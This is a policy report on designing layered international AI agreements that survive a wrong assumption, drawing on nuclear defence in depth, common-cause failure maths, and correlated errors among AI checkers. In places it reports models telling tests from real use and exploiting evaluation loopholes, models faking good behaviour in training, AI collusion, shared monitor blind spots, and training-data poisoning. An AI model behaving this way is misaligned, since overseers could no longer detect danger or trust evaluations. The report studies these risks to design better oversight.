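# Layered strategies for international cooperation on AI: designing agreements that survive a wrong assumption

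## What is a layered strategy, and why consider one for AI agreements?

A layered strategy for international cooperation on artificial intelligence (AI) combines several protective measures that rest on different assumptions. If one assumption turns out to be false, the measures that rest on the others still give some protection. Engineers have long used the same idea, often called defence in depth, in nuclear power stations, aircraft and computer networks, where they place several layers of protection between a hazard and the harm it could do. The argument for applying it to AI agreements is that governments negotiating over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, cannot know how developers will build such systems in five years, or which governments will still want to cooperate by then.

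### A treaty that only counts chips

Most proposals for an AI treaty rely on controlling compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. AI chips are expensive and specialised, they come from a handful of factories, and a frontier system needs thousands of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft of such a treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards AI far beyond human ability as an extinction risk. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It also bans anyone from gathering more computing power outside monitored facilities than 16 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips provide. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

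The full draft contains much more than chip rules, but suppose governments adopted only those. They register every chip, and inspectors watch every declared data centre. This works as long as a dangerous system needs a large building full of chips, and it works less well as the number of chips needed falls. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a job that needs 10,000 chips would need only 1,000 after a little over two years and 100 after a little over four. A single invention can also bring a large saving at once. In the same estimate, the transformer, the network design behind most current models, accounts for a 7.2-fold saving.

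Smaller data centres are harder for satellites to detect. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites can usually find a site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks odd on a building of its size. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment resembles that on hospitals and supermarkets, and at 100, the whole facility fits inside a 12-metre container. One image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. The 10,000-chip figure rests on that single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better, so the exact size at which detection fails is uncertain. Some existing chips could be hidden in such sites, since researchers can trace only 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips made so far to an owner. The paper estimates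 that around a million would remain unaccounted for after more tracing.

The treaty could miss the danger even with a perfect register. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect substantial danger to come from further training of finished models or from running them. Limits on large initial training runs don't cover either activity.

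This report centers on critical assumptions, which are beliefs about the world that would make a measure or a whole strategy fail if they were false. One example is the belief that dangerous AI needs many chips. If it is false, a treaty that only counts chips has no other measure to fall back on.

### Redundancy, diversity and independence

A layer is a measure, or set of measures, that still gives some protection if the other layers fail. A chip register and the inspectors who check it are probably one layer, because the inspectors need the register to know where to go, and the register is only as reliable as their checks.

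How much a second layer adds depends on redundancy, diversity and independence. Redundancy means having more than one means to the same end. Electropedia's entry on *redundancy* (2014), part of an international vocabulary of electrical engineering, allows the alternatives to be identical or different, as long as any one can do the job whatever state the others are in. Diversity means that the alternatives work in different ways. Independence means that if one fails, the others are no more likely to fail.

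The Union of Concerned Scientists' *DIBs on Nuclear Power Plant Safety* uses alarm clocks to explain the difference between redundancy, diversity and independence. Someone with an important appointment sets several clock radios. These are redundant, but a power cut silences them all. Adding a wind-up clock, a mobile phone and a friend who promises to call makes the alarms diverse, so no power cut can stop them all. They can still fail if the same tired person sets every alarm for 7 p.m. instead of 7 a.m. Letting relatives set some of them makes the alarms more independent. Engineers call the power cut and the wrong setting common-cause failures because one shared condition disables several layers at once.

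Satellites, aircraft and electricity records can all miss a hidden data centre for the same reason. They are redundant and even somewhat diverse, since a camera and a meter measure different things, but they all rely on the building being large and using a lot of power. Koopmanschap and Barten found that power monitoring degrades along the same path as satellite imagery. Whistleblowers and sales records help because they work differently, although a small site also employs fewer people who might talk.

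A better candidate for a second layer is the part of Scher and colleagues' draft treaty set aside above, which would restrict research that makes AI more capable and check compliance through interviews and whistleblower programmes. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research. Monitoring these people does not depend on dangerous systems needing many chips. The restriction would also support the first layer by slowing the algorithmic progress that erodes the chip rules.

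### Five levels of defence in a nuclear power station

Nuclear engineers have worked out the idea in the most detail. Their early designs had three levels of defence, and they added more after studying severe accidents, including the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by an expert group that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes the resulting five-level structure. The report is usually called INSAG-10.

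1. The first level prevents abnormal operation and failures. Its means are cautious design with wide safety margins, good construction and trained staff.
2. The second level detects failures and controls abnormal operation. Relief valves and automatic limits on reactor power, for instance, bring the plant back to normal before it reaches its protection limits.
3. The third level controls the accidents that the designers planned for, such as a burst coolant pipe. Dedicated safety systems take over, mainly to save the reactor core from damage.
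4. The fourth level deals with severe conditions beyond those plans. Staff try to keep the containment structure intact and to limit any release, with whatever equipment they have, down to any available source of fresh water.
5. The fifth level is off-site emergency response. Once a significant release has happened, the authorities measure radiation, shelter or evacuate people and control food supplies.

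Each level comes into play when the one before it has failed. The advisers put prevention first because a plant behaves less predictably the further it drifts from normal conditions. They still insisted on the fifth level, however unlikely it was to be used. They also said that a plant may not keep running without one element of its defence just because others remain.

The IAEA advisers called independence between levels "a key element" because a failure at one level must not spread to the next. Independence is hardest to maintain in fires, floods and earthquakes. An earthquake, for example, can start an accident and disable the equipment for dealing with it at the same time. The advisers therefore wanted duplicate safety systems to be physically separated, and to have different designs where a shared manufacturing or maintenance error might disable identical ones.

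Practice has not always followed the principle. In the IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024), the same advisory group reviewed more than 25 years and judged the concept still valid, but asked plant designers and operators to strengthen independence, redundancy and diversity at all levels. The group also warned that small reactors on one site may be more prone to common-cause failure, partly because they may share a control room or a reactor pool. If designers find independence hard to secure in a plant they designed themselves, negotiators should expect to have to work for it in an agreement.

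The best-known picture of layered defence comes from the psychologist James Reason, who compared each barrier to a slice of Swiss cheese with holes that open and close at random. An accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* points out that this picture draws attention to randomness rather than deliberate action. That suits hospital errors, but a government that means to cheat on a treaty will look for the holes, so treating their alignment as chance understates the risk.

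*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) includes a Swiss cheese diagram and concludes that layering flawed safeguards can offer much stronger protection than any one of them, though it recommends no particular policy. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on the report. It compares defence in depth to the mix of vaccines, masks and hand-washing that holds back an infectious disease. For AI, the mix would include measures outside the model, such as controls on the materials for a biological attack. According to the report, layers mainly address accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, and may do less against broad social effects such as disruption of the labour market. The report's evidence concerns safeguards in companies and societies, so it supports layered treaties only by analogy.

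Technical safeguards for AI may not fail independently of one another. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that combining several safety techniques, each meant to suffice alone, can greatly reduce the probability of failure. The size of the reduction depends on whether the techniques share failure modes, which the paper also examines.

### What layering is not

A layered strategy uses several safeguards against the same hazard at the same time. People sometimes describe this as not putting all one's eggs in one basket, which confuses it with spreading bets. An investor who spreads bets divides money among alternatives and hopes the gains will cover the losses. Governments do this when they fund three lines of safety research and expect one to succeed. Two countries that sign one agreement on AI-assisted bioweapons and another on AI in nuclear command have also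 spread their diplomatic effort, but if the bioweapons agreement collapses, the nuclear one does nothing about pathogens. A layered strategy would include another safeguard against AI-assisted bioweapons that still works after that agreement fails.

The other alternative is one very strong safeguard. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, argue against only strengthening the first line of defence when a system is complex, failure would do serious harm and the threats are uncertain. They describe an accident over Goldsboro, North Carolina, on 23 January 1961, when an American B-52 bomber broke up in the air and released two nuclear bombs. One bomb, which had four safety mechanisms, began its detonation process. The fall disengaged one mechanism and the break-up of the aircraft disabled two more, leaving a single low-voltage switch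 to prevent the detonation. The accident supports having a fourth mechanism, but the four gave much less protection than four independent mechanisms would have, because one crash caused all three failures.

INSAG-10 also argues that using several layers makes it easier to gather evidence of reliability. If a plant has several independent levels of protection, each part needs only moderate reliability, and moderately reliable parts fail often enough for engineers to observe the failure rate. A single safeguard has to be so reliable that its failures are too rare to count, so confidence in it rests more on calculation than on experience. The argument applies well to AI treaties, because nobody has any record of a near-perfect AI inspection regime.

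Sometimes, however, a second independent level is not possible. If a reactor's pressure vessel suddenly bursts, for example, little can be done afterwards. For such cases the IAEA advisers accepted several precautions against the one failure: better materials, regular inspection, careful siting and extra safety margin. It is then right to build one strong safeguard. If AI agreements are often in this position, that is a serious objection to layering.

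### Why restraint can leave a state exposed

Unlike a power station, a government that holds back a dangerous technology has rivals, and it loses ground to those that carry on. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Under a deal between the United States and China without enforcement elsewhere, they thought the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

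Mistrust adds a second difficulty. When one state takes steps for its own safety, another may see them as threats and respond in kind, leaving both less secure although neither wanted a contest. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. Export controls that keep chips away from reckless developers also hold back a rival's economy and armed forces. Chips kept in guarded, inspected sites for peaceful use would let their owner move quickly if it abandoned the agreement, a risk that Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Inspections can ease such fears, but they can also leak secrets. Scher and colleagues think voluntary declarations would not be enough, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

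This gives states a reason for layers that reactor designers do not have. A state risks less by trusting its partner if it keeps some protection even after the partner cheats. But if the state's backup is its own reserve AI programme, the partner has a reason to start one too.

### Five assumptions behind an AI agreement

Agreements on frontier AI can depend on any of five critical assumptions, and a drafter can check which of these each measure requires.

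1. Large amounts of countable compute remain necessary. Scher and colleagues concede that their draft would not be robust to a different way of building AI that needed far less computing power.
2. Parties admit inspectors. The draft gives inspectors continuous physical access to chips, at least initially. Koopmanschap and Barten, who studied only technical feasibility, warn that legal, commercial and sovereignty objections may bite before the technical limits do.
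3. Governments want the agreement to last. Leaders who come to suspect a secret project abroad may decide to leave and build first.
4. Danger shows in tests before it does harm. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could escape notice before release.
5. Every capable actor is inside. Against outsiders, Scher and colleagues would use export controls, then sanctions, and finally direct disruption of their projects.

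The chip-counting treaty works only if the first, second, third and fifth of these assumptions all hold. It doesn't need the fourth, because its limits are fixed in advance rather than triggered by a test result. An agreement that let companies proceed until an evaluation found something alarming would depend most on the fourth.

The assumptions also depend on one another. When the compute needed for a dangerous system falls, more states and companies can build one, so if the first assumption fails, the fifth tends to fail too. Governments that lose interest in an agreement will also stop admitting inspectors and policing their own researchers. The restriction on research, which looked like a good backup to the chip rules, would then fail along with them. Loss of political will is therefore the failure that the other layers of an AI treaty are least able to compensate for.

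## How much protection do several imperfect layers give?

Three checks that each miss 30% of treaty violations might together miss 2.7% of them if their failures are independent, or nearly 30% if they miss mostly the same violations. Researchers have measured how far real safeguards fall short of the protection that independent failures would give.

### The product rule

Suppose the members of an agreement that caps the size of training runs look for violations with satellites, chip records and whistleblowers. Suppose also that each of these layers misses 30% of violations, independently of the others. Out of 100 violations, the satellites would miss 30, the chip records would miss 9 of those 30, and the whistleblowers would miss 2.7 of those 9. The share that independent layers all miss is the product of their miss rates, so n layers with the same miss rate m together miss mⁿ. A fourth layer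 would cut the share missed from 2.7% to 0.8%, and ten layers would miss about six violations in a million.

The protection that several imperfect safeguards give together depends on whether they fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* gives the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all ten fail together only once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, the ten protect no better than one, and a single technique that failed 1% of the time would be ten times safer than all ten.

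Most real combinations lie somewhere between these cases. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), a study of AI models that check claims, uses a standard result in probability to limit how often two checkers can both be wrong. That rate can't exceed the better checker's error rate. It is also at least the product of the two error rates, unless each checker tends to be right where the other is wrong.

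### One condition that defeats every layer

A simple model of common-cause failure adds one condition, with probability c, that defeats every layer at once. A violator might, for instance, use sites too small for satellites, chip records or whistleblowers to pick up. The rest of the time the layers fail independently, each with probability m. All n layers then miss a violation with probability

c + (1 − c)mⁿ

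Suppose each layer still misses 30% of cases overall, but the shared condition occurs in 10% of cases and makes every layer fail. If m is each layer's miss rate in the remaining 90%, then 0.10 + 0.90m = 0.30, so m is about 22%. If the layers fail independently in those remaining cases, three layers together miss 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.22³, or about 11%. That is about four times the 2.7% that three fully independent layers would miss.

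| Layers | Missed if independent | Missed with a 10% shared condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 11.0% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 10.2% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 10.0% |

Adding more layers of this kind cannot bring the total miss rate below 10%, because the shared condition defeats them too. Improving the layers hardly helps either, since halving m would still leave three layers missing 10.1% of violations. Halving the shared condition to 5%, with each layer still missing 30% overall, would reduce the total to 6.7%. Adding a fourth layer that escaped the shared condition would instead reduce it to 5.5%, even if that layer missed half of all violations. A drafter who can add only one more check should therefore prefer one that works differently from the existing layers, even if it is mediocre, over a good one of the same kind.

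The 10% here is only an illustration. If the shared condition is a loss of political will, c could be much higher.

Layers can also fail together when no single condition defeats them all, because some violations are harder to detect than others. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) takes a model of this effect that Eckhardt and Lee developed for software and applies it to AI systems that write and test code. Suppose half of all violations are easy to detect and each layer misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard and each layer misses 50%. Each layer misses 30% on average. Three layers miss 0.1% of the easy violations and 12.5% of the hard ones, or 6.3% overall, compared with 2.7% if all violations were equally hard to detect.

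For two layers, the joint miss rate is the product of their average miss rates plus their covariance, which measures how far the same cases are hard for both layers to catch. In this example the product is 9% and the covariance adds 4 points. The covariance can also be negative. If each layer did well on the half of cases that were hard for the other, both would miss only 5% of cases, compared with 9% if they were independent. Ghanem credits Littlewood and Miller with showing that deliberately different methods can achieve this. A chip register and interviews with researchers might complement each other in this way, since a secret project with few chips probably needs unusually good researchers.

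### Misses and false alarms

The calculations so far count a violation as detected if any one layer raises an alarm. Under this rule, a false alarm from any one layer is also enough to accuse a compliant state. Suppose each layer has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm in each annual review, independently of the others. The chance that none of the three does so is 0.95³, or 85.7%, so a compliant state faces a false accusation in 14.3% of reviews. Over ten years, the chance of at least one false accusation is about 79%.

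The parties could agree to act only when at least two of the three layers raise an alarm. False accusations then fall to 0.7%, but missed violations rise to 21.6% because the parties miss any violation that two layers miss.

| Alarms needed to act | Violations missed | False accusations |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 2.7% | 14.3% |
| Two of three | 21.6% | 0.7% |
| All three | 65.7% | 0.01% |

The better rule depends partly on how common violations are. If a state cheats in 2% of reviews, only about 12% of accusations under the one-alarm rule would be correct, compared with 69% under the two-alarm rule. Governments that heard seven false accusations for every true one would probably stop taking them seriously. A graded response could ease the problem, with one alarm leading to questions or a visit and two to an accusation.

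The 10% shared condition hardly changes the miss rate under the two-alarm rule, which is 21.4%, because the rule already loses most of the benefit of independence. Shared causes of false alarms matter more, such as a forged document that could mislead several layers at once. If such causes account for 2 percentage points of each layer's 5% false-alarm rate, the two-alarm rule produces false accusations in 2.3% of reviews, three times as many as before.

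### A violator who looks for the shared weakness

In the model, each violation has a one-in-ten chance of falling into the shared blind spot. But a government that finds the blind spot can put every violation there, which raises the share that the layers miss from 11% to 100%.

Suppose the violator has a 50% chance of finding any given weakness. If one weakness defeats all three layers, violations escape detection about 55% of the time. If each layer has a separate weakness, and misses 30% of violations when the violator hasn't found it, the figure is about 27%. A shared weakness helps the violator because it has to find only one weakness to defeat every layer.

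Ghanem makes a similar point about software. Anything shared by the systems that build, defend and test a program also gives an attacker a single target. For example, an attacker who slips corrupted files into widely used training data could affect all of these systems at once. The evidence below comes mostly from accidents and ordinary mistakes, so it probably understates what a deliberate violator could achieve.

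### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Software engineers once hoped to use the product rule through N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and a computer runs them all and takes the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

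Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its answers with those of a trusted program.

The versions were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. Given their failure rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests if their failures had been independent. Instead, two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many, and eight failed together on two of the tests.

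Versions from both universities failed together, so similar training at one university doesn't explain the result. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, some programmers used an angle to check whether three points lay on a straight line, but allowed for only one of the two angles that indicate a line. They made the same mistake separately because the same part of the problem was hard for all of them, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

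The programs were short, most of the programmers had little professional experience, and the experiment covered only one problem. Knight and Leveson concluded that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, but they did not call it useless. Some of the method's proponents criticised the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson described it as a test of one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures.

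Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent at the reliability life-critical software needs. This weakens the case for several moderately reliable layers in INSAG-10, the nuclear safety report, because engineers can test each layer but must still assume how the layers fail together to estimate the reliability of the whole.

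Treaty verification has a more modest goal, so a test could be useful. If inspectors staged 200 mock violations, three independent layers would miss about five of them, and three layers with the 10% shared condition would miss about 22. The inspectors would have to vary the violations widely, or they might never expose a weakness that nobody had thought of.

### Common-cause failures in nuclear reactors

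Nuclear regulators have kept records since the 1990s of layers failing together. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a database with contributions from nine countries, which together operate 202 reactors, about 48% of the world's total. The database contains 2,197 events in which one cause impaired two or more components, usually similar ones doing the same job, such as a plant's backup diesel generators. In 173 events, every component in the group failed completely. In another 267, at least two but not all failed completely.

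A group-year is one set of similar components observed for a year. Complete failures happened about once in 1,200 group-years, but the rate differed widely between components.

| Component | Group-years | Complete failures | Group-years per complete failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel generators | 7,259 | 36 | 202 |
| Centrifugal pumps | 40,242 | 48 | 838 |
| Motor-operated valves | 32,497 | 10 | 3,250 |
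| Digital instruments and controls | 59 | 5 | 12 |
| All components | 209,430 | 173 | 1,211 |

The figure for digital equipment comes from only ten events, five of them complete failures, so it is too uncertain to use as a rate. It is still a reason to be cautious about verification that depends on identical software at many sites.

Human action in design or operation caused more of the complete failures than manufacturing defects did. Chatri and colleagues also examined 142 events linked to poor safety culture and found that staff actions and inadequate procedures contributed to about 77% of them. The same people often follow the same procedure on every component in a group, so one mistake affects the whole group. The researchers suggest having different staff test and maintain duplicate components. A treaty inspectorate that sent one team with one checklist to every site would have the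 same weakness.

Different kinds of equipment can fail together too. The database includes nine events that affected more than one type of component, and these tended to involve electrical power, diesel generators or connected pipes. Across a whole plant, the IAEA's *Implementation of defence in depth for next generation light water reactors* (1997) lists human failure as one of the things that can defeat several levels of defence at once.

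The reactor data can't supply a value of c for an AI treaty, since pumps and diesel generators have little in common with satellites and whistleblowers. The way the countries collected the data could be more useful. One country often has too few common-cause failures to study, which is why they pool their records. A country can see the shared data on a component only if it provides its own complete record for the same period. Governments could exchange records of failed AI safeguards on similar terms and use them to estimate c instead of guessing.

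### Seven alignment techniques and seven ways to fail

No such record exists for the more advanced methods of AI alignment, which aim to make AI systems behave as people intend. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai therefore compare the methods by argument. They take seven techniques:

- Human feedback: people rate a model's answers, and training favours the answers they rate highly.
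- AI feedback: another AI system does the rating, using written principles.
- Weak-to-strong training: a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.
- Debate: two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- Representation engineering: researchers find and alter the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty.
- Scientist AI: a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals of its own.
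- Iterated amplification: a person splits a hard task into parts for weaker AI systems, then trains them on the combined result.

The analysis checks each technique against seven conditions that could make it fail. Developers might refuse to accept the drawbacks of safety measures, such as lower performance. AI might become extremely capable or improve in sudden jumps. A model might learn early in training to fake good behaviour, and several systems might collude. Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, might cause bad behaviour in many other areas. Judging an answer might be about as hard as producing it. Good behaviour in training might not carry over to new situations.

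| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Narrow bad training | Hard to judge | New situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | holds | fails | fails | holds | fails | fails | fails |
| AI feedback | holds | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Weak-to-strong training | holds | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Debate | unclear | fails | holds | fails | fails | fails | fails |
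| Representation engineering | holds | holds | fails | holds | holds | holds | fails |
| Scientist AI | fails | unclear | holds | unclear | holds | holds | holds |
| Iterated amplification | fails | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds | fails |

"Fails" here means that the condition creates a real chance of failure, which may be well short of certainty.

The first three techniques are the easiest to add to current training methods, but their weaknesses overlap almost completely. Every condition that threatens human feedback also threatens AI feedback and weak-to-strong training, so on this analysis, adding both to human feedback would give no extra protection against any of the seven conditions. Debate and representation engineering make a better pair because the only weakness they share in the table is behaviour in new situations, which threatens six of the seven techniques. However, Dung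 and Mai note that nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice or fits with current training methods.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and their table contains no measurements or probabilities. Parts of the table conflict with their text. In the table, they mark iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. They mark the effect of capability on Scientist AI as unclear, but in the text they count capability as a way for it to fail. They also left out monitoring, safety evaluations and governance, which are the safeguards closest to the layers of a treaty. Their method would still suit a treaty well, with verification measures as the rows and critical assumptions as the columns.

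### AI systems that check each other

Inspectors would probably use AI systems to search satellite images, compare chip sales with declarations and examine the code of training runs. Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that using several models from different companies would give inspectors far fewer independent layers than the number of models they use.

Two groups have repeated the older software experiments with AI. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's original task to AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry tests. On a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. The most common fault was a geometric error that appeared across languages and in most of the agent systems.

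Majority voting still helped. On average, single programs failed 387 times and groups of three failed 131 times. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which produced more than half of all the failures. The worst groups of three failed on 419 tests, and voting could not prevent this because at least two members failed each of those tests.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used a wider range of tasks, having 12 models write programs for 224 problems in five languages. About 66% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than independence would predict, and on unusual inputs the share rose to 72%. Majority votes among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain expected from independence. With five programs from the same model,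 the figure was 24%. Changing the instructions to the models made little difference.

The researchers also examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of the failures came from the same mistaken idea. A team that looked only at which tests failed would have overestimated how diverse those programs were.

The results are similar when AI models judge statements, which is closer to what an inspector would need. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether the second follows from the first. Kohli then estimated how many independent judges would carry the same information, which is n / (1 + (n − 1)r) for n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r. With a correlation of 0.39, the nine judges were equivalent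 to 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise that number above 1/r, or about 2.6, a limit similar to the 10% floor in the common-cause model.

The nine models' majority vote was right 72% of the time, while independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Picking only the best model from each family did not help. Panels of people did better, with the equivalent of four to six independent votes. But many of the items were ambiguous, and newer models have since overtaken those in the panel, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

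The evidence is mixed on whether a panel of AI models outperforms its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 AI judges beat every individual judge, even though its votes were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. Inspectors have no answer key for secret violations, so they often won't know which model is best. A panel would at least protect them from relying entirely on a bad one.

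For 98.4% of the Colombian law questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly. Inspectors could use more of that knowledge by investigating whenever any model raised an alarm, but they would also face more false alarms.

Researchers disagree about whether models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that they do, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found stronger correlation among more accurate models. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite in code, where stronger models' failures were less like those of other models, perhaps because weak models share simple errors that strong ones avoid. They did not test the largest frontier models.

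Errors by models from the same two developers can be closely correlated on one task and almost independent on another. In Kohli's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most similar errors of all 36 pairs, with a correlation of 0.60. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a Claude and a Gemini model had an error correlation of 0.74 on 568 forecasting questions. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between the two families over 62 tasks. The studies measured errors differently, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they show that inspectors can't assume models from different developers err independently. Inspectors would have to measure independence on the work they want the models to do.

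Company records can also fail to show connections. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* describes two models from different companies with no publicly stated link. The models gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Ghanem points out that two organisations with separate management, money and technical staff can still share blind spots because they license the same model. If two rival governments each brought an AI system to check the other's data centres, the two systems might share blind spots without either government knowing.

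Using models from different families helps somewhat. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, it reduced the correlation between two checkers' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but they still shared a blind spot. Ghanem expects more from checks that don't rely on a trained model, such as conventional analysis software and mathematical proof, although each covers only certain kinds of fault. People can also provide independence, as long as they reach a view before they see the machine's answer.

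## How can parties choose a strategy when they disagree about the future?

To work out how much a set of layers would protect them, governments need probabilities, such as the chance c that one shared condition defeats every layer. Negotiators over AI have no agreed value for c. One government might put the chance that its rival cheats at 5%, and another at 80%. Flood and drought planners have similar disputes and have developed ways to compare strategies without settling the disputes first.

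### Deep uncertainty

Analysts call this situation deep uncertainty. *Agreeing on Robust Decisions*, a World Bank paper by Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues (2014), says it exists when the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, how the main forces produce outcomes, how likely different outcomes are, or how much each outcome is worth. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from ample records, but nobody has such records for AI treaties.

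AI policy involves all three kinds of disagreement. Experts dispute whether dangerous systems will keep needing many chips, and governments differ over how much growth or military advantage they would give up for safety. Estimates of when human-level AI will arrive also vary widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reported early in the year that prediction markets pointed to the 2030s. The median estimate in a large survey of researchers was 2047, for a more demanding definition, while some heads of leading AI companies expected human-level AI within one to four years. People with similar training who looked at the same data often disagreed.

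Kalra and colleagues recommend that parties test their options under many assumptions and seek agreement only on the decision. The usual approach is to agree on assumptions first and then calculate which option does best. Because the result depends on the assumptions, people may argue for whichever ones favour the option they already want. Kalra and colleagues give the example of a system to protect New Orleans from the strongest hurricanes, which would cost about $20 billion. Under one set of assumptions, the expected benefits are $1.3 billion or $6 billion, depending on how heavily the analyst discounts the future, so the system looks like a waste of money. Other plausible assumptions put the benefits anywhere from $0.6 billion to $92 billion.

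### Robust Decision Making

The best-known method of this kind is Robust Decision Making, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed around 2000 at RAND, an American research organisation. It is used to find a robust strategy, meaning one that does acceptably well across many plausible futures, even if it is not the best in any of them. The method draws partly on assumption-based planning, a way to identify the beliefs that a plan depends on. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes four steps.

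1. The parties state their goals, list what they are uncertain about and propose one or more strategies.
2. Analysts run each strategy through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, with different assumptions each time.
3. They search the results for the conditions that separate the futures where a strategy succeeds from those where it fails.
4. The parties use those conditions to revise the strategy, or weigh up whether a fix is worth its cost. They repeat the process until they settle on a strategy.

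RAND used the method in 2007 to help the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California. The agency's 2005 plan relied on raising groundwater use by 75% and recycled water use by 600%, and it did not account for climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 possible futures running to 2030. The agency counted the plan as failing if its total cost, including shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate, and the plan failed in about 120 of the 200 futures.

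Only three of the six uncertain factors mattered, and only in combination. The plan failed if rainfall dropped by at least 10%, the amount of rain seeping into aquifers dropped by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. RAND then tested an adaptive version with the same early investments. Every five years, the agency would check the gap between supply and demand, and act if it exceeded a set threshold. That alone cut the failures to about 30. The agency chose the adaptive version and added some early investment in recycling and in storing water from wet years, which reduced the failures to 25. Making every possible early improvement would have removed almost all the failures, but it would have been harder to carry out.

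Nobody had estimated how likely each future was, so the 60% figure is not the original plan's chance of failing. Lempert and colleagues report that the analysis won support even from customers who doubted climate change. They are describing their own method, and the futures they tested run to 2030, so the case is better evidence that the method helps people agree than that it leads to good outcomes.

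Another RAND analysis shows how much can depend on one assumption about politics. In 2007, the US Congress was considering whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had found that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that Congress would not compensate uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 factors and found that at almost any other level of compensation, the guarantee would save money.

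Negotiators could test a chip-counting treaty in the same way, varying how fast algorithms improve, how many chips stay hidden and when a rival starts to cheat. Their model would be much weaker than the water agency's because a rival government, unlike rain, responds to the plan. Counts such as "fails in 120 of 200 futures" would therefore mean little, but the results might still show which combinations of conditions would make the treaty fail.

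### Changing course at agreed triggers

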